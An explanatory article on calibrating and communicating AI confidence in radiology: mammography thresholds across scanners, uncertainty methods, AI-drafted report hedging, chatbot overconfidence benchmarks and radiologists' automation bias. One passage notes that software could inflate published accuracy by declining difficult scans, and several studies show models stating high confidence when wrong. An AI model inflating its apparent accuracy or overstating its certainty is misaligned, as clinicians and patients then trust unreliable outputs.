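With the common threshold, the AI failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images. A separate threshold reduced that to eight, but the AI's sensitivity on the Philips scanner was still only 77%, counting cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative screen. The gap in scores remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics, so differences between the women probably don't explain it. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

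The evidence on thresholds is weaker than the evidence on scores, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms and only 35 of the Philips cases were cancers. Still, a radiologist who moved from a Siemens site to a Philips site and kept the same idea of what counts as a high score would miss cancers.

Software updates can have similar effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a British programme where the vendor's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Google's mammography AI also needed a new threshold when researchers ran it live at 12 sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A hospital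 therefore can't assume that an AI's scores will keep their meaning after a single calibration.

### How far can the score be trusted for this patient?

Even if a hospital has done all this and its scores match the cancer rates, a radiologist can't tell from a particular score whether the image was clear or blurred. Developers have several ways to estimate this case-level uncertainty, but none captures it fully.

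#### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly an AI spreads its probability across the possible answers. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit at 50–50, 0.47 bits at 90–10 and 0 when the AI gives one answer 100%.

When there are only two possible answers, entropy adds no information to the score because it is calculated from the score alone. The patient with a typical but ambiguous mass and the patient who moved during the scan both have a score of 50%, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. In screening, nearly every woman's true risk is far below 50%, where the entropy of a calibrated score rises with the risk, so a list of the "most uncertain" cases would be almost the same as a list of the highest-risk ones.

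Entropy also isn't guaranteed to show how likely the network is to be wrong. An overconfident network has low entropy even when it is wrong, and a softmax has to divide 100% of the probability among the classes the network was trained on, even if the image shows something else.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting weights. Developers average the networks' scores and use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. A version that needs less computation runs one network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random, a technique called dropout.

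An ensemble can distinguish cases whose average predictions have the same entropy. If two networks both give a patient 50%, their outputs both indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but the estimate depends heavily on which network is used. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases. Subtracting the mean of the two networks' individual entropies leaves 0 bits of disagreement in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

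But networks can agree and still be wrong, just as two radiologists can miss the same cancer. Networks trained on the same images can share a weakness. If few of those images were Philips mammograms, the networks might all give a cancer on a Philips mammogram the same low score.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces sets of answers with a mathematical guarantee that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

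Suppose a developer has 99 lesions with known BI-RADS categories. For each lesion, the developer records the probability that the AI gave to the correct category, then finds the highest value that at least 90 of the 99 probabilities reach. If that value is 25%, the set of categories reported for a new lesion includes every category to which the AI gives at least 25%. A lesion with 70% for category 3 and 30% for 4A gets both categories, while one with 90% and 10% gets only category 3. The set will include the correct category at least 90% of the time on average, even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated.

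The guarantee is an average over all patients, which makes it weak for rare diseases. In a population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, software that returned the set "no cancer" for everyone would be right 99.4% of the time and miss every cancer. Developers can set a separate cut-off using only women with cancer, but they need at least 99 known cancers to guarantee that 99% of women with cancer have "cancer" in their set. With fewer, the method can meet that target only by including "cancer" in every woman's set. The Swiss study had 130 cancers from two years of screening, but fewer than 99 came from any one scanner.

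The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients, as if all had been drawn at random from one pool. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) gives changes in scanners and patient populations as a reason to measure uncertainty, but the standard guarantee no longer holds when those changes occur. If the "correct" category is a radiologist's opinion, the set covers that opinion, which may differ from the biopsy result.

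### When the likeliest category is misleading

Some developers want AI to produce BI-RADS categories directly, as in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025). In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) use only hypothetical numbers to show how a model can correctly choose the most likely category and still give a misleading picture of the patient's risk.

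In their example, an AI predicts which category a reference radiologist would assign to a lesion after a full work-up. It gives 70% to category 3 and 30% to category 4A. Suppose 1% of category 3 lesions are cancer and 6% of 4A lesions are. Among 1,000 lesions with this output, about 700 would be category 3, with 7 cancers, and 300 would be 4A, with 18 cancers. The risk is therefore 25 in 1,000:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

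If the software reports only "category 3", a doctor will assume the risk is at most 2%, the ceiling for that category. With these numbers, category 3 is the most likely answer whenever its probability is above 50%, but the risk stays above 2% until that probability reaches 80%.

Humpherys and Jones identify two errors in reporting only the top category. One is that it discards the other probabilities. Two patients could each have a 70% chance of being in a state with a 1% risk, while the remaining 30% is on a state with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other. Their overall risks would be 1.3% and 27.7%, yet the software would give both the same label with the same confidence.

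The other error is to assume that lesions the AI labels category 3 have the same cancer rate as lesions that really are category 3. The labelled group includes some 4A lesions, so its rate is higher. A hospital can fix this by measuring the cancer rate among lesions with each AI label, but the label still omits the AI's probability for each lesion. If half the labelled lesions had a 95% probability of being category 3 and half had 55%, their cancer risks would be 1.25% and 3.25%. The measured rate would be 2.25%, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

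#### Moving the model to another clinic

The 70% and 30% also depend on how common each category was where the model was developed. For example, category 3 and 4A lesions might have occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10 at the clinic where it was developed, but occur in a ratio of 60 to 40 at the hospital now using it. The hospital can correct the output by multiplying each probability by the category's new share divided by its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

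| | Category 3 | Category 4A |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| New share / old share | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.10 |
| Product | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| Corrected output | 28% | 72% |

The patient's risk is now 0.28 × 1% + 0.72 × 6%, or 4.6%, and the most likely category has changed from 3 to 4A, although the image is the same. The clot detector needed the same kind of correction when it moved to a hospital with fewer clots. The correction assumes that lesions in each category look the same and carry the same risk in both clinics, so it wouldn't fix the Philips scores, which changed because the images were different.

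#### When the weighted sum fails

The weighted sum is valid only if, once the category is known, the image adds no information about the risk of cancer. Philosophers and statisticians call this condition rigidity. If a lesion would be unusually worrying for a 4A, its risk in that category might be 10% instead of 6%, and the sum would be too low. If it looked unusually harmless for either category, with risks of 0.5% and 3%, its true risk would be 1.25%. The sum of 2.5% would wrongly place the lesion above the ceiling, and the label "category 3" would be a better guide. These errors can occur even with a perfectly calibrated model and an accurate table of average risks.

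For breast lesions, the category probably doesn't capture everything the image could reveal. If it did, an AI score would separate cancers from benign lesions within any one category with an AUC close to 0.5. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, the AUC was 0.685 within category 4A and 0.908 within 4B and 4C combined. The second figure partly reflects the difference between 4B and 4C, but the first comes from a single category.

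Developers can avoid the condition by training and testing a model on biopsy results and follow-up, so that it estimates cancer risk without predicting a category first. Humpherys and Jones recommend comparing the weighted sum with such a model where possible. Predicting categories first makes most sense when a developer has radiologists' categories for many patients but outcomes for few.

### Four ways to report the result

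The lesion in the example could lead to any of these outputs:

| Type of output | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Category | "Category 3" |
| Probability | "2.5% risk of cancer" |
| Full distribution | "70% category 3, 30% category 4A" |
| Cannot assess | "No estimate: images blurred" |

The case for categories is that they lead to an action and radiologists already know the system. Categories also hide score differences too small to matter, and a hospital can check a few categories with far fewer cancers than it would need to check every score from 0 to 100. But their usefulness depends on how they are defined. Categories that divide normal mammograms into ten equal groups are convenient for sorting a worklist, but they give a doctor little help in deciding whether to recall someone.

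A probability is more useful than a category for a decision near a threshold, since 2.5% and 9% both fall in category 4A. A doctor can also combine it with information the AI didn't have, such as a new lump. The main objection is that the probability has to be accurate for the local patients and scanner. An uncalibrated "2.5%" is worse than a score presented only as a rank, because it looks more precise. Small numbers may also seem too reassuring. In US screening, even women with Genius AI's highest scores have an average risk of about 4%, which a busy reader might dismiss. This is a reason to show the usual threshold for action beside the probability, rather than a score inflated to 95%, which would overstate the risk.

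The full distribution matters most when the possible answers have very different consequences. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest pain. The AI's leading diagnosis, at 52%, is acid reflux or a similar condition, but heart attacks, lung clots and other serious causes make up 30%. The risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 5.6% across all the possible diagnoses, compared with 0.1% for the leading diagnosis alone. For a single question such as "is this cancer?", though, one accurate risk estimate is enough for the decision, and a list of percentages would slow down someone reading hundreds of mammograms. Hospitals could store the distribution for later checks without displaying it.

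An AI's score should become a category only if the cut-offs are risks of disease measured on the hospital's own equipment and patients, and the probability stays visible beside the category. The subdivision of BI-RADS category 4 reflects a similar choice.

None of these outputs covers an image the AI can't interpret. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* describes categories 3 and 4 as suitable when a specialist is highly uncertain about the other categories. Building that rule into software is risky because a woman with an unreadable scan could get category 3 and wait six months when she needed a repeat image that day. Category 0 and the liver system's LR-NC are better models because they replace the estimate with a reason for not giving one.

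Software can already decline some examinations. In the Swiss study, the AI couldn't process 485 mammograms because of incomplete images or other technical problems. The harder cases are those like the Philips mammograms, which received ordinary-looking low scores. A "cannot assess" output would need to cover images from scanners on which nobody has validated the AI, as well as files it can't open. Hospitals would also have to count these cases when they report accuracy. Otherwise a developer could improve the published figures by having the software decline difficult scans. Readers of lung scans similarly had a higher sensitivity when researchers left out the nondiagnostic ones.

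## Can AI that writes radiology reports state how sure it is?

A hospital can compare a mammography score with outcomes because the score is a number. In reports drafted by AI, any doubt appears in words such as "likely" or "may represent". A radiologist checking a draft needs to know which sentences are most likely to be wrong. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues) cites a 2025 evaluation that rated one model's reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

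### Where the hedges come from

Most report-drafting systems are vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and generate text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers train them on scans paired with radiologists' reports so that they give a higher probability to each word the radiologist wrote. If the radiologist wrote "likely pneumonia", training raises the probability of that phrase for that scan, whether or not the patient had pneumonia.

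In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched 276,778 chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset, for 35 hedging terms. They found 155,542 uses, about one for every two reports, and nearly half were "likely", "may" or "appears". Radiologists differ widely in how often they hedge, so a model trained on their reports learns a blend of their habits.

A radiologist's doubt can also have a different cause from the model's errors. A radiologist might hedge because the patient moved during the scan, while the model might be unreliable because its training data contained few examples of a rare disease that radiologists recognize easily. The model would then tend to write about that disease as firmly as radiologists do, even when it was wrong.

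### Hedges as training labels

Before AI could draft whole reports, developers mostly used reports to label images for classifiers. The best-known example is CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays that Stanford researchers released in 2019. A rule-based program searched each report for mentions of 14 observations and labelled each mentioned observation present, absent or uncertain. Developers then had to decide what to do with the uncertain labels.

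Suppose 100 reports say "possible pneumonia" and 40 of the patients have it. The options have different effects:

| Treatment of "uncertain" | What the model learns from these 100 images |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | Nothing about pneumonia |
| Count it as absent | None has pneumonia, which is wrong for 40 |
| Count it as present | All have pneumonia, which is wrong for 60 |
| Make it a third class | A radiologist would hedge |

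The Stanford researchers found that the best of the four options varied between conditions, but all four discard the difference between "probable" and "cannot exclude". Rabaey, Moon and colleagues argue in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* that rules can't measure the strength of a hedge because a phrase's meaning depends on its context. They also describe implicit uncertainty, which arises when radiologists leave things out of the report.

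Newer methods keep more of the information. Some give each phrase a probability or a range of probabilities, as Wang's team did for chest X-ray reports. UR2-MLLM links each hedge to the part of the image it describes. Another recent method, ConRad, instead trains a model to predict the quality of its own reports, without using the radiologist's hedges.

### How to tell imitation from a useful warning

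A model's hedges are useful if the hedged statements are wrong more often than the plain ones. But a model can pass that test by imitation alone, as these invented results show:

| Statement in the draft | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely pneumonia" | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| "Pneumonia" | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| "Likely effusion" | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| "Effusion" | 80 | 8 (10%) |

Overall, 34% of the hedged statements are wrong, compared with 16% of the plain ones. But within each condition, statements with "likely" are wrong as often as those without it. The model has only learned that radiologists hedge more about pneumonia, which is harder to identify. A better test is to compare hedged and plain statements about the same finding.

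Even that test is imperfect, because images that are hard for radiologists are often hard for software too. A model that only imitated radiologists might hedge on those images and get partial credit. The most revealing cases are those where the radiologist was sure and the model was wrong, because imitation alone would not lead a model to hedge there.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, test whether a model's confidence depends on the image. They ask a model the same question about two real scans with different correct answers, and select cases where it is right about the first and wrong about the second. They then measure how often confidence falls from the first scan to the second, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no consistent response. A stricter version uses only cases where the model gives the same answer to both scans, so a change of answer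 can't explain the change in confidence. In their experiments on medical image questions, the model's stated confidence matched its correctness only weakly, while estimates based on the network's internal activity did substantially better.

### UR2-MLLM: looking again where radiologists hedged

UR2-MLLM treats a hedge as a cue to re-examine part of a chest X-ray. Chen and colleagues trained it in three stages, starting from an open model with 3 billion parameters:

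1. They matched hedged phrases to anatomical regions on about 101,000 images and trained the model to mark the regions where a radiologist had expressed doubt.
2. They trained it on 1,909 examples of written reasoning. In about two-thirds of them, a hedged sentence leads the model to output the region's coordinates and pointers to that part of the image, then describe what it shows.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward covered format, agreement with the radiologist's report, coherence, and whether the description fitted the chosen region better than random regions of the same size.

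On 3,858 test cases, the model's accuracy across 14 labels was 78.7%, compared with 76.9% for the best earlier model. Its average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14.0, compared with 6.3 for the best earlier model. Removing the second look before the reinforcement learning stage reduced the average F1 score from 13.6 to 3.9, so the second look seems to help. But the reports were still poor. Judged against the radiologists' reports, the final model averaged 32% sensitivity and 18% positive predictive value.

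The model was also only slightly better than chance at deciding when to look again. By Chen and colleagues' standard, 35.0% of the test cases needed a second look. The final model took one in 51.6% of cases and covered 64.3% of those that needed it. These figures imply that about 44% of its second looks were needed, compared with 35% if it had picked cases at random. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 35%, exactly what chance would give. (Chen and colleagues elsewhere give the final rate of second looks as 74.5%, which would make the choices worse than random, but that conflicts with their finding that precision improved.)

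Training also made the model use some hedges more often than radiologists do. The final model used "appears" 8.1 times per 1,000 words, compared with 2.0 for radiologists, and "suggestive of" 4.7 times, compared with 0.5. One likely reason is that a language model had rewritten sentences in the second-stage examples to include a hedge from a list of 12. The list included "perhaps" as well as "consistent with", which the New York lexicon uses for certainty above 90%.

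Chen and colleagues present one example as a success, but the model's reasoning would have badly misled a radiologist who used it to judge the model's certainty. The reasoning describes a pleural mass that "appears to be consistent with a tumor". After a second look, the model writes that the findings are not consistent with a tumour, then raises concern about lung cancer anyway. The radiologist reported no mass, and the model's final report didn't mention one.

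Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the placement of hedges in 50 reports. The average score rose from 2.38 to 2.56 out of 5 after reinforcement learning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They didn't test whether hedged sentences were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so UR2-MLLM's hedges may be only imitation. They acknowledge that hedging words are a coarse measure of uncertainty and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities instead.

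### ConRad: rewarding accurate confidence

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConRad, a method that trains a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, an open medical model, on its own successes and failures. The model receives a patient's chest X-rays and the reason for the examination, writes the findings, and then outputs a confidence score from 0 to 10.

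During training, a separate language model compares the draft with the radiologist's report and gives it a quality score, called GREEN, from 0 to 1. The score rises with matched findings and falls with clinically significant errors. If *s* is the quality score and *p* is the stated confidence divided by 10, the reward is:

100 × [*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a report with a quality score of 0.3, the reward depends on the stated confidence as follows:

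| Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −76 |
| 3 | −61 |
| 5 | −69 |
| 9 | −164 |

The reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the report's quality, and a confident claim about a poor report brings a heavy penalty. The model generates several outputs for the same images, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Only the part of the output that states confidence affects the updates, so training doesn't teach the model to write different reports.

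Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR cases and compared it with six alternatives. The last column below shows how strongly confidence correlated with the quality score.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with no extra training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Training it to copy quality scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Average probability of the words in the report | 0.531 | 0.340 |
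| Probability of "true" when asked if the report is correct | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Agreement between several drafts | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Small network that reads the model's internal activity | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

Without extra training, the model was extremely overconfident. Its reports averaged 0.257 in quality, so a calibration error of 0.642 suggests that its confidence averaged about 0.9.

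The correlations are more informative than the calibration errors, because a model can get a low calibration error by giving every report the same confidence. Training the model to copy quality scores cut the calibration error by two-thirds but barely changed the correlation, so the model had mostly learned that its reports were poor on average. ConRad improved both measures, though its confidence explained only about 19% of the variation in quality. Its lead over the small network was modest, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

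ConRad also transferred to IU-Xray, a dataset it hadn't been trained on, where the calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.034. Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't give a correlation for that test, so the result doesn't show whether the model's confidence was higher for its better reports.

#### Confidence for each sentence

In a second version, trained on 1,500 cases, the model states its confidence after every sentence. The reward uses the same formula, averaged over the sentences, with *s* equal to 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration error fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and the AUC for separating supported from unsupported sentences rose from 0.558 to 0.633. The published counts imply these rates:

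| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 1,683 | 28% |
| 6 or 7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 8 or 9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

Sentences with higher confidence scores are more likely to be right, but the model is still overconfident at the top of the scale. Deleting the low-confidence sentences would be risky, since more than a quarter of those scored below 6 were supported. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging them for review instead.

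The evaluation didn't compare right and wrong sentences about the same finding, so some of the AUC of 0.633 could come from learning which kinds of sentence are usually right. If "no pneumothorax" is nearly always correct, a model can safely give it high confidence without using the image.

#### What did clinicians think?

Three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports on a scale from "reject" to "accept". The correlation between the model's report-level confidence and the raters' average score was 0.069 before ConRad training and 0.268 after it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say the trained model's scores are well aligned with clinicians' judgment. This overstates the result, because with only 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.268 runs from about zero to 0.5. ConRad's AUC for identifying reports in which most raters accepted every sentence was 0.610, not far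 above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The main training and test results also depend on a weak reference standard, the radiologist's report. A sentence counts as wrong if the report doesn't support it, even if the radiologist missed the finding or left it out. ConRad's confidence therefore predicts agreement with a radiologist's report, not the probability of disease.

### General-purpose models

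People can also upload scans to a general chatbot and ask how sure the chatbot is. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues) reported an accuracy of 83% for radiologists and 30% for GPT-5 on 50 difficult cases. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3.0 Pro outperformed radiology trainees on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

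The second version of the test, from 2026, also measures confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know" for zero points. A confident answer earned full points if right and lost the same number if wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over cases it couldn't answer reliably. Open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

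This scoring rewards a model for choosing well when to answer, but not necessarily for good calibration. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, a model scores best by reporting full confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It would gain nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% chance, a distinction that ConRad's reward does encourage.

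*NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain scans, also found that the most accurate models weren't the best calibrated. Gemini 2.0 Flash stood out on calibration, but GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had stronger overall diagnostic results.

#### The same confidence, right or wrong

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer*, compared right and wrong cases of the same answer. They showed eight open-weight models 3,888 single MRI slices from people treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and healthy volunteers, and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. One of the models, Gemma-4-12B, gave these average confidence levels:

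| Answer | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or abnormality | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The model was more confident when it answered "tumour", but no more confident when that answer was right. Among the glioma patients, its "tumour" answers were right more often than its "no tumour" answers, so confidence seemed to predict correctness. Among the healthy volunteers, every "tumour" answer was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. A hospital that checked the model only on patients with known tumours could trust its most confident answers, which would be wrong in healthy people.

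Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept the models' answers about the glioma patients. Even with hindsight, no threshold kept any model's errors to 5%. If 10% errors were allowed, Gemma-4-12B could handle 24.4% of slices and the other models at most 2.5%. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it doesn't change which answers have the highest confidence.

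These models were fairly small and saw one slice at a time, so the results may not apply to Claude or Gemini. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found overconfidence in three families of models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and asking for confidence in different ways didn't eliminate it.

#### Answering without enough evidence

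*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer when researchers removed slices from brain MRI scans. The models had to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, from cancer that had spread from elsewhere in the body. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced scans answered "unsure" every time. On complete scans, GPT-5.4 answered "unsure" for 3.3% of one type of MRI sequence and 8.9% of another. Telling it to answer "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient barely changed those rates, but made it abstain more often on the reduced scans. The wording of the question may therefore explain some of the reluctance to abstain.

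Some models don't reliably abstain even when they have no mammogram to interpret. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image in place of the mammogram, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. Lingshu, a medical model, chose it for the unrelated photograph but not for a blank or missing image. MedGemma, the model family behind ConRad, almost never chose it. A hospital would need separate software to confirm that such a model had received a usable mammogram.

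## How do radiologists respond when they see an AI's confidence?

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps patients only if radiologists use it well, neither ignoring the AI nor always following it, which would leave its mistakes uncorrected. Researchers have tested how radiologists respond by showing them AI output, sometimes with deliberate errors, on scans with known answers and measuring how their readings change.

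### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

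| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

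These figures compare results after right AI suggestions with results after wrong ones, so they probably overstate the harm relative to having no AI. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories when they read alone, so the right suggestions may have improved their results too. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the numbers directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

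A smaller study of brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers interpreted 20 scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

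An AI that fails to mark a cancer can be just as misleading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at these cases less, so the AI seems to have affected both how they searched the images and how they judged them.

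In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested that one remedy is to show radiologists how confident the AI is, for example by giving a probability for each output.

In a simulation in Ankara, showing a percentage was not enough to protect junior doctors from inaccurate AI estimates. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Each resident saw either a reasonable estimate or one that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

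When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right management 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (89.3%, down from 90.7%). Early-stage residents followed many of the wrong estimates even though they trusted them less, giving them a median trust rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the reasonable ones.

This is weak evidence about showing uncertainty, because the error was in the percentage itself and the residents had no warning that it might be unreliable. The percentages also fitted BI-RADS badly, since the "correct" AI risk for a category 3 case was between 33% and 66%, while the BI-RADS upper limit for that category is 2%.

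### The Collab-CXR experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from a set of experiments with real AI probabilities, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In these experiments, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The data are public under the name Collab-CXR. The AI, an academic model trained on the CheXpert images, gave a probability for each of several findings. The radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether the finding needed treatment or follow-up.

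Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each. Nobody could remember an earlier reading, but the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's answers on the same patient.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
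- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Memory of the AI's answer couldn't affect the first reading, but any change might come from looking twice.

The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists, and a finding counted as present if their probability estimates averaged more than 50%. "Accuracy" in these experiments therefore means agreement with experts. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

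The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

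The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own and harmed those who would have been correctly confident that a finding was absent.

Scores of 40% or 50% made radiologists perform worse, even though such scores mean the AI is unsure whether the finding is present. Ideally, radiologists would rely mostly on their own reading in these cases, and the AI would do no harm. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that displaying a probability will be enough.

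### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with what they should have concluded from the two sources of evidence. In the correct calculation, a radiologist starts with their own odds that a finding is present and multiplies them by the strength of any *new* evidence in the AI's score. In logarithms, this is a sum:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

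Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had estimated weights of *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The researchers concluded that, besides underweighting the AI, the radiologists mistakenly treated its score as independent of their own reading. Both came from the same X-ray, so the AI's score often reflected a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account. Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer.

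Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the probability at 50%. The AI then gives 30%. Because that is above the 10% base rate, it looks like evidence for the finding, and taken alone it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. A radiologist who mistakenly treats the score as independent evidence, with the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, moves from 50% up to 59%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than the radiologist's.

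But the AI gives the same shadow a lower probability than the radiologist does. Perhaps, among past patients to whom radiologists gave 50% and the AI gave 30%, only 40% had the finding. In that case, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate to 40%.

The real radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. To work out the correct answer, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how often a finding was present for each combination of AI and radiologist probabilities. They then sorted the unaided readings by what would happen if the radiologist ignored the overlap:

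| A radiologist who ignores the overlap would move | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, which is why the average effect looked like nothing.

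Radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The simpler explanation that they fear lawsuits and only ever revise their estimates upwards can't account for this. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a version of this explanation, in which the radiologist reports whichever probability is higher, and it fitted the data less well.

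Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists made the second mistake because they combined the evidence badly or because they misunderstood what the AI's scores meant. The radiologists had seen 50 examples and a summary of the AI's performance before they started, but they weren't told how often a finding was present when the AI gave 40% and they gave 50%. Nobody could work that out from a few dozen cases. Radiologists might learn to use the scores better with months of feedback on their own patients, but these experiments were too short to test that.

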